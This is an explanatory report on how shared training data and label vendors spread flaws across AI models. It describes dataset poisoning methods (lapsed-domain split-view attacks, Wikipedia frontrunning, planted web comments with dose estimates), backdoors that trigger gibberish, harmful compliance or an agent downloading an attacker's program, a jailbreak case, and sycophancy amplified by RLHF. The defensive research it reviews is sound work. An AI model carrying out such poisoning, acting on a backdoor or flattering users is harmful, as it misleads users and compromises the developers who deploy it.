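Most of these studies cannot isolate the effect of training data. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models that had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, but their analysis had no variable for shared data. The factors they included explained between 34% and 61% of the variation in agreement. The rest could come from data, training methods or the questions.

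A flawed test can also make models appear to share mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake, and the best models will do so most often. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so random guessing is a weak baseline. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that preserved how often each model chose each wrong option. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still shared significantly more wrong answers than expected with two of three Claude models. The paper lists shared pretraining biases, common misconceptions and flawed questions as possible reasons. Ali's *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) studied 24 models and traced their largest pattern of shared error, apart from overall skill, to a preference for certain answer letters. It also found that this pattern depended on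 a single model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, which avoids answer keys, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It defines each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If all three models always forecast 50%, their errors would match perfectly.

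Experiments that vary the training data are better evidence of cause, but their results are mixed. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared image classifiers and found that their errors were least correlated when they were trained on different datasets. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that the choice of text affected what small language models learned more than their random starting point did, but that this effect shrank during training. It concluded that training data "only very partially explains" the similarities between models. However, in an appendix on Falcon Mamba, which has an unusual architecture, Goel and colleagues give tentative evidence that data matters more than architecture.

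Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of how pretraining data affects safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they gave the same safety training to small models built from 25 data recipes. The recipe explained about half of the variation in how often the models' safeguards failed, but made little difference to which prompts caused the failures. Shared pretraining data might therefore make several models weak without giving them identical weaknesses.

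In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a shared supplier. They took 20 varied classifiers of handwritten digits and trained them all on labels from one teacher model. Afterward, the classifiers shared more weaknesses, though each one's failure rate barely changed. The classifiers also trained on the same images, so comparing them before and after doesn't separate the teacher's influence from that of the images. Digit classifiers are also very different from commercial language models.

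Together, these experiments make it plausible that shared data causes shared failures. But none of them introduced a defect at one supplier and traced it into several developers' models, and they provide no reliable estimate of how often this would happen.

### One supplier or several

A reasonable case for concentration is that a large vendor can afford a permanent security team more easily than a ten-person start-up can, and an outside inspector can examine one company more thoroughly than four. If inspection cut a single supplier's risk from 2% to 0.4%, its customers' risk would be about a twentieth of the 7.8% they would face with four uninspected suppliers at 2% each.

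Customers of a shared supplier can also benefit from each other's checks. If each of five developers has an independent 30% chance of noticing a defect in the same data, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The others benefit only if that developer warns them or the supplier, and it may be reluctant to help its competitors.

The more harm simultaneous failures do compared with separate ones, the safer the shared supplier must be. In the five-developer example, if five simultaneous failures do no more harm than five separate ones, sharing is better at any risk below 2%. If they do ten times as much harm, the shared supplier's risk must be below 0.2%. However, an attacker has more reason to target a supplier that serves five developers than one that serves only one, so concentration may raise the chance of an attack even as it funds better defences.

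Developers also process shared material differently. Bommasani and colleagues also adapted shared foundation models to new tasks and found that the adaptation method affected how often the resulting models failed together. Contrary to their prediction, in their image tests, models trained from scratch on a narrow dataset failed together more often than models adapted from CLIP, a shared model with much broader training. They suggest that CLIP's broader training prevented the adapted models from learning the narrow dataset's quirks. If so, a good shared source can make failures coincide less often.

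*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a single system can also be diverse internally. In its hiring simulations, firms did best when they all used one algorithm that combined many independent estimates, and slightly worse when each used a different algorithm. Similarly, a data vendor could have separate teams grade the same answers, then investigate their disagreements. That would protect against one careless team, but not against somebody who altered the combined dataset before delivery.

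Quality can matter more than variety for ordinary mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong 3.7% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this to 2.8%, while halving the error rates instead lowers it to 1.7%. In one of the team's tests on 15 models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, shared errors rose slightly.

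Correlation accounts for more of the joint risk when defects are rare. If each model has a 2% chance of a defect and the correlation is again 0.3, the first term of the formula is 0.04% and the second is about 0.59%, so more than 90% of the joint risk comes from correlation. Separating suppliers therefore does more to protect against an occasional serious defect than one would expect from the results for everyday errors.

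## Skewed coverage and poisoning in web crawls

Most open pretraining collections start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, which removes material that developers might have wanted. Because anyone can publish a web page, the archive can also pick up planted text that developers don't want, although most of it never reaches a model.

### From web page to training text

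Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article about lead in the town's drinking water. A crawler that follows the usual conventions first reads the site's robots.txt file, where the owner can name crawlers that may not copy its pages. If the file excludes CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, the article stays out of Common Crawl's archive.

When CCBot saves a newspaper page, it copies the HTML, the code that the newspaper's server sends. It doesn't run the JavaScript programs that fill in parts of the page afterwards, so anything they would have loaded is missing. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because almost all the slots were still empty. Buying advertisements would therefore be a poor way to poison a crawl. Comments, however, are usually part of the HTML, so CCBot copies them with the article.

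A developer then has to turn the HTML into plain text. Two open datasets, Dolma 3 and DCLM, contain text extracted with Resiliparse, a program designed to keep the main content and discard menus and other clutter.

The Dolma 3 pipeline then uses simple rules to reject pages from blocklisted addresses and pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. It keeps a page only if a language classifier gives the text a more than 65% probability of being English and the text contains at least two very common English words, such as "the". Two more classifiers then sort the page by topic and score its quality, and the page must reach the minimum score for its topic.

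Deduplication removes copies. If forty other papers reprint the article about lead, the training set may keep only one version.

These filters score each page as a whole, so they can let a planted comment on a well-written article into the training data. They also discard a reader's careful correction if the rest of the page fails.

### What blocking and filtering leave out

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the robots.txt files of the world's million most visited websites and found that 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, and 10.6% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. Compliance is voluntary, but two earlier studies it cites found that the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed these files.

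News outlets differ sharply in how often they block. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at 3,668 of them, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check:

| Outlet's rating | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

If 100 neutral outlets and 100 right-leaning ones all published the same amount, a crawler blocked at these rates would copy 42 of the neutral outlets and 96 of the right-leaning ones. About 70% of the text it collected from these 200 outlets would then come from right-leaning ones.

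The rates in the table are for OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. The study gives no such breakdown for CCBot, but it reports a similar pattern for CCBot across a broader set of about 15,200 websites, sorted by whether Democrats or Republicans in the United States shared their links. In this set, 18.5% of the sites with balanced audiences blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of those with strongly partisan audiences on either side. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, balanced and partisan sites blocked CCBot at almost equal rates (2.6% and 3.0%).

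FineWeb, a filtered version of the crawl, changed much less than in the imaginary example. The share of its text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, presumably counting only text from sites with a partisanship score. The share from outlets with high ratings for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused either change, and some sites may have published more or less.

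The share of FineWeb text that scored well for educational value rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. Old copies of blocked pages also remain in circulation. FineWeb-Edu is an educational subset of FineWeb, and more than 20% of its text from crawls before 2024 came from pages that sites had blocked Common Crawl from accessing by August 2025. Blocking therefore mainly reduces coverage of recent material. A model trained on the crawl may get much of a newspaper's reporting from 2019 but hardly any of its reporting on a new drug's side effects.

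When a site blocks CCBot, every corpus built from later Common Crawl crawls lacks the same pages, and better filtering can't recover them because those crawls never copied them. Developers can sometimes get the missing pages by paying for access. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers while excluding others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Teams that rely on free data are probably missing the most.

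Filters also create gaps. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research showing that the filters for C4, another dataset made from Common Crawl, disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. To make FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated half a million snippets for educational value, and a simpler program trained on those ratings scored hundreds of millions more. If the language model undervalued practical advice in informal English, everyone who trains on FineWeb-Edu gets too little of it. Developers can recover filtered pages from the raw crawl, but not blocked ones.

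The study measured datasets and did not train any models, so it can't show how much these gaps change a model's answers. A shift of a few percentage points in the mix of sources may have little effect, especially after post-training. The effect could be larger on subjects that only a few reliable outlets cover.

### Pages that change after indexing

Some datasets consist of links instead of stored copies. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and each user downloads the images separately. The owner of an address can change the image after the dataset's maker has seen it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this split-view poisoning, because the maker and later users see different content at the same address.

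An attacker can do this without breaking into a website, by buying domain names that lapsed when their owners stopped paying for them. The team found that lapsed domains costing no more than $60 a year in total would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, another image dataset. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day it came out, lapsed domains costing less than $1,000 hosted 0.1% of its images.

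To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and recorded incoming requests. The domains returned only error messages, so nobody received poisoned data. Over six months, the team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues then tested the possible damage by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and training an image model on it. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of trials. In a separate test, the attack made an image-safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The team checked two datasets and found no sign that anyone had already carried out such an attack on them.

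Their remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one pixel of an image changes its hash. The dataset's maker publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. The makers of six of the datasets adopted hashes, and the team added a checking option to the most popular download program.

The hash check also discards images that have changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in the original copy of one dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Looser hashes tolerate resizing, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

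A matching hash also proves only that the user received the same content the maker collected. If that content was already poisoned, the hash still matches.

Split-view poisoning affects only the laboratories that download a dataset's images after the attacker buys the domain. Common Crawl, by contrast, stores the pages themselves, so a later change to a website can't alter an existing crawl. But any harmful content that CCBot has already copied goes to everyone who downloads that crawl.

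### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy its live site and instead regularly publishes a snapshot of all its articles for bulk users. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently. An attacker can deliberately exploit this without buying anything, a tactic Carlini and colleagues called "frontrunning".

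To carry out the attack, someone must predict when the program will copy a particular article. Wikipedia's snapshots followed a regular schedule, and in most cases the team could estimate the time to within about half an hour. Roughly a third of corrections to bad edits took more than an hour. From these figures, the team estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if nobody limited or banned the accounts used. The team worked only from public edit records and changed no articles.

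An attempt on that scale would almost certainly attract attention. But 6.5% of English Wikipedia's more than six million articles is at least 390,000, and even a thousandth of that could be enough for some backdoors. Smaller editions can be more exposed. In 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and datasets in those languages often rely more on Wikipedia.

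Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer aim at a particular moment. With an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, the protected share would be:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.9

Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Neither defence would stop false statements too subtle for editors to notice.

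These remedies don't work for Common Crawl. There is no trusted earlier version of the web to compare hashes with, and no editors check every page. A large change to a page isn't necessarily suspicious, since a shop may replace its whole catalogue overnight. Developers could accept a claim only if it appears on many different websites, but an attacker could then plant it on more of them.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

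*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers usually described poison as a share, which made large models look safer. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a 0.1% share is 260 million tokens, which would be difficult to plant.

The team trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each had about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes also had versions with half and twice as much text, which made eight set-ups. The team trained each set-up with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated every combination three times:

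8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models

A poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger, then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

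The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text to dilute the poison, but the extra text made no visible difference.

Another group of experiments used a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The team took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family and continued its training on data mixtures that were 0.1% to 5% poisoned. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. More training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the team had spread the poisoned examples through the data.

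The team also trained the Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, which reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. This offers limited reassurance, because the examples corrected exactly the behaviour the team had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write examples against it.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where developers adjust a finished model with a smaller dataset. The team taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave the German backdoor a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The order of the data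 mattered too. The Llama model's backdoor almost disappeared when all the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already tested, at higher doses, whether a gibberish backdoor survives ordinary post-training. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then trained them further on clean example answers and clean preference data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect: a gibberish backdoor, a backdoor that made the model repeat private instructions, and a planted preference for certain products or false facts. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist.

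The gibberish attack persisted even at a dose of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is a little over twice the size of the 250-document attack, so the smaller attack would plausibly persist too. But gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the result may not extend to harmful compliance, which safety training specifically targets.

More recently, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* described a backdoor that would do much more damage. Its trigger caused a model operating a computer to issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and after clean post-training, at least one of 32 attempts produced the command for 92.7% of test prompts with the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% with the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% with the 0.6-billion model. With another type of trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%.

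Poisoning 0.1% of the training data took 100 million tokens in this experiment, far more than 250 documents. The largest model still issued the command occasionally when 0.0005% was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because the poisoned models did about as well on them as clean ones. However, the team added its documents to FineWeb after the dataset's makers had filtered it, so the experiment does not show how many would have survived the filters.

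### Planted comments and the filters

Graf and colleagues measured that missing step for comments on web pages. As calculated earlier, their measurements imply that planted text has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data through a randomly chosen page, and about a 4% chance once the attacker has posted it. Three sets of filters caused most of the losses after posting, and deduplication caused none. The basic rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left.

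At about 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 planted comments in the training data would have to try roughly 250 / 0.0013, or 190,000, pages. Most of those attempts would end immediately because the page has no comments. The number of comments that the attacker would actually have to post is much smaller:

250 / 0.0395 ≈ 6,300

A real attack would be harder for several reasons. The researchers placed their text in saved copies of pages, where it replaced existing comments, so no spam filter or moderator screened it. CCBot would also have to crawl the page again after the comment appeared. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% let visitors post without an account. Limiting the attack to those pages would cut the 0.13% to about 0.03%.

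Writing a better comment doesn't seem to help the attacker much. When Graf and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. The quality of the host page probably matters more. This suggests that developers should filter comments separately from the articles above them, as Graf and colleagues recommend. They also recommend comparing successive crawls of a page to find recently added text.

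The 0.13% estimate comes only from the Dolma 3 pipeline. A developer that removes all comments during text extraction would have a rate near zero, and one with looser quality rules would have a higher rate.

Planted comments that get through can still lose their effect during instruction tuning, the training stage that uses example answers. This stage cut the 19-point preference shift in the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to 2.6 points. A dose a hundred times smaller, 0.001% of the training text, produced a shift of 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it. When the claims appeared as plain text without question-and-answer labels, there was no measurable shift after instruction tuning at this model size.

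### Why the two results don't combine

Together, these findings do not establish that 6,300 comments could plant a backdoor in a commercial model. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as their target, but that number comes from experiments with a different kind of poison. The experimenters put gibberish documents averaging about 1,700 tokens each straight into the training data, whereas the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words and contained no gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor, or that pages containing a long run of random tokens pass the filters at the same rate.

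250 comments would fall far short of even the lowest dose that Graf and colleagues used to plant preferences. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. If 4% of posted comments reach the final data, an attacker would have to post around 260,000 to produce a shift that instruction tuning mostly removed. For a model with a hundred times as much training text, the required number might stay the same or grow a hundredfold. Neither study tested whether planting preferences depends on the number of comments or on their share of the training text.

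The two kinds of poison differ even more in how well they survive rewriting. Some developers have a model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on pages that had already passed the filters. The gibberish attack survived in only 1.2% of the pages, while false claims about which company is better survived in 65.3%. If a developer kept only the rewritten pages, an attacker would need about 80 times as many gibberish documents to get the same number through, but about one and a half times as many false claims.

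Rewriting also often removes triggers. In a test with harmful questions and answers, the harmful content survived rewriting in 70% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting may therefore help defend against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but it offers little protection against false claims in fluent English. The rewriting model also becomes another supplier whose faults can spread.

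### Reported cases outside the laboratory

The best-known report of poisoning in a commercial model is the DeepSeek R1 case mentioned earlier. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes the text on GitHub as a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety rules, for more than 25 models. A user could reportedly get R1 to drop its restrictions by asking it to follow Pliny's example, without supplying the text of a jailbreak. The post says this worked without a live internet connection and concludes that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks in training.

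That explanation is plausible, since developers routinely train on public code repositories. But the post shows no training data from DeepSeek and no comparison that would rule out other explanations. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news articles or social media and then role-played a jailbroken model. It might also have responded the same way if the request had named an invented person. Testers could check by changing the name, or by giving the same request to models whose training data predates the repository.

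Banerjee and Aarne state the claim more firmly than their source does. They write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1, but their only source for the incident is the post that Pliny co-wrote. It is unclear whether this was data poisoning in the strict sense, because Pliny published the jailbreaks for people to use and the post doesn't show that the aim was to alter a future model. The case is reasonable evidence that public jailbreak text might weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but weak evidence that anyone has deliberately planted a backdoor through the web.

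The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. When a chatbot repeats one of the network's false stories, it can be unclear whether the model learned the story in training or found it through a web search during the conversation. The remedy depends on which happened, because an operator can remove a website from search results immediately, whereas a claim learned in training may remain until the developer retrains the model.

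An answer that links to one of the network's pages probably came from search. Testers can ask the same question with search switched off, and they can ask about stories that first appeared after the model's training data ended, which it can't have learned in training. An audit that leaves search on measures the effects of search and training together. Even a false story that a model repeats without search may not have come from the network, which copies much of its material from other Russian sources. If several companies' chatbots repeat the same new story, they may share a search index rather than a training corpus.

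## How bias in human labels enters models

The labels that annotation vendors supply can lean consistently in one direction, even though the people who write and rank the answers seldom mislabel on purpose. The lean can come from the instructions they receive, the tastes they share or how fast they have to work.

### From instructions to behaviour

Suppose a developer tells a vendor that it wants its chatbot to be respectful. The vendor writes guidelines for hundreds of workers, including one to prefer answers that respect the user's own view. A worker then sees a message from a user who has sudden chest pain, thinks it is indigestion and asks what to take. Answer A urges the user to call emergency services. Answer B agrees that it sounds like indigestion and recommends an antacid. The worker follows the guideline and ranks B higher, although nobody at the developer wanted that result.

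The developer uses many such rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. A widely used formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

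1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73

The worker chose B, which the reward model had given only a 27% chance. Training raises B's score and lowers A's, and a less expected choice causes a bigger adjustment. With a step size of 0.2, each score moves by 0.2 × 0.73, or about 0.15, and the predicted preference for A falls from 73% to 67%. If the worker had chosen A, each score would have moved by only about 0.05, in the opposite direction.

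The reward model uses the same network to score every answer, so this change can also raise the scores of other answers that agree with the user. When the developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, the chatbot may start agreeing with users about tax law or medication as well as chest pain.

### Why more labels don't remove a tilt

Imagine two answers so evenly matched that careful judges would split 50–50. With 10,000 independent judgements, the typical random error in the measured share is:

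√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005

The random error is half a percentage point, so if the guidelines push the true share to 53%, the measured share will almost always fall between 52% and 54%. A million judgements would cut the random error to 0.05 points, but the result would still be about 53%, so the extra labels would only make the developer more confident in a biased figure.

Training can then magnify the tilt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains a chatbot against a reward model. In this idealised form, the odds that the chatbot gives one answer and not the other change as follows:

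new odds = old odds × exp(β × (r(a) − r(b)))

Here β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. A 53–47 split corresponds to a score difference of ln(53/47), or 0.12. A chatbot that originally gave each answer half the time would give the favoured one 53% of the time with β at 1, 77% at 10 and 95% at 25. Developers usually penalise large departures from the original model, which limits this effect.

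Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, produced a similar effect with simulated annotators. They added a signature to each answer and gave the annotators a preference for certain kinds of name, strong enough to decide roughly 70% of choices between equally good answers. They then trained a model on the annotators' rankings using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Training raised the model's probability of using the favoured kind of name from 50% to 96%.

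Their remedy estimates each annotator's bias during training, and it removed 81% to 95% of the shift. But somebody has to name the suspect feature in advance, and the labels reveal only how annotators differ from one another. They can show that one annotator likes bullet points more than another does, but not whether both like them too much, because the votes would look the same if bullet points really improved the answers. The developer has to settle that question with evidence or a judgement from outside the dataset.

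### The pull towards agreement

One of the better-studied biases is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when they are wrong. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

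Agreement is often appropriate, of course, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by judging whether each user's claim was valid. They calculated how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
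|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement in human labels therefore varies between datasets rather than being a fixed human trait. The instructions and the choice of annotators probably matter a great deal, but the questions and answers also differed, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

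Shapira and colleagues looked for the same bias in public reward models. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the team generated several answers to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers increased agreement with the false belief on those questions and reduced it on the others.

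However, most sycophancy may begin before models are trained on human rankings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

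This is good evidence that rankings are not the only cause, but human labels could still be a source of the bias. Vendors also sell example answers, which are used at the earlier stage. Many of the example answers used to train these models came from commercial models that had gone through preference training, so they could have passed on a bias from the rankings used in that training. Olmo 3, one of the three models, was trained on preference pairs drawn from the answers of Alibaba's models, so its results provide little evidence about human rankings.

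### Length, layout and favourite words

Annotators also respond to how an answer looks. In a sample of training data studied in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Length mattered less in the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

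Reward models can rely on an answer's style more heavily than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more structured, then had people and models choose between the versions. The models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time, most often on vague and jargon-filled answers, which the models favored much more than people did.

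A bias against admitting doubt may matter more for safety. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, and all of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on such scores would be rewarded for sounding certain when it is guessing.

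Some preferences are so small that nobody thinks to mention them in guidelines. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that people preferred texts containing many of the words that chatbots overuse. It left open whether this preference came from the evaluators' backgrounds or from the task. Outsiders can hardly settle the question for commercial models because, as *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) points out, there is little public information about their evaluators.

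### When annotators disagree

Bias in labels is easiest to define when one answer is clearly better, but often people want different things. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A single reward model scores direct answers higher, and the chatbot may then give them to nearly everyone. If 60% of a vendor's workers prefer direct answers but only 40% of the developer's users do, training favors the style that most users don't want.

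Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models poorly matched the opinions of several demographic groups and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to reflect a particular group's perspective did not fully solve the problem. A more varied group of annotators won't help equally with every task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found strong links between annotators' backgrounds and their judgements of offensiveness and politeness, but minimal links in some other data.

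People are also inconsistent in their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it much better, but only 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result fits the argument in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some labels reflect stable preferences and others reflect almost nothing. Random inconsistency averages out over many labels, but workers with no real preference may rely on a cue such as length, and if many of them use the same cue, the resulting bias does not average out.

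### When several developers get the same tilt

Developers are most likely to end up with the same bias when they buy the same finished rankings or rubrics. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told Huxiu that vendors design some datasets with a laboratory for its exclusive use but may deliver others to several customers.

If developers share only the workers, their own instructions can counteract the workers' habits. Suppose the workers favour long answers by two points. One developer asks for thorough answers, which adds three points, and another asks for brief ones, which subtracts three. The first developer's data then favours long answers by five points, and the second's favours short answers by one. If neither developer gives instructions about length, both inherit the two-point bias. Separate instructions therefore help only with biases that somebody has thought to address,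 which probably don't include the preference for certain words.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models that come close to sharing a single data supplier. All four used the same public collection of preference data, though two started from Google's Gemma models and two from Meta's Llama models. On average, they favored vague answers and jargon. But three commercial models that the team tested as judges also showed strong biases, preferring flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The shared collection may therefore not be the main cause of the reward models' biases.

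Developers can also overcorrect a bias. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose makers had selected data to remove that preference, penalised long answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. If several developers buy data with the same correction, their models share the new bias.

### Pay, deadlines and monitoring

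Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, but the work can be irregular. ifeng's article about people who train AI, based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes projects that stop without warning and workers who drop everything to rush through new tasks before they run out. Nearly all the Mercor workers interviewed said that as projects went on, requirements grew, time limits shrank and pay fell. One woman's third project was harder than her first and paid $8 an hour less.

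Mercor tracks contractors' hours with Insightful, a program that monitors their computer activity and can lead to deductions for time it classes as unproductive. A television writer who feared being removed from a project began switching the tracker off while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid after reaching the time limit. The company says it needs such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from cheating by using AI.

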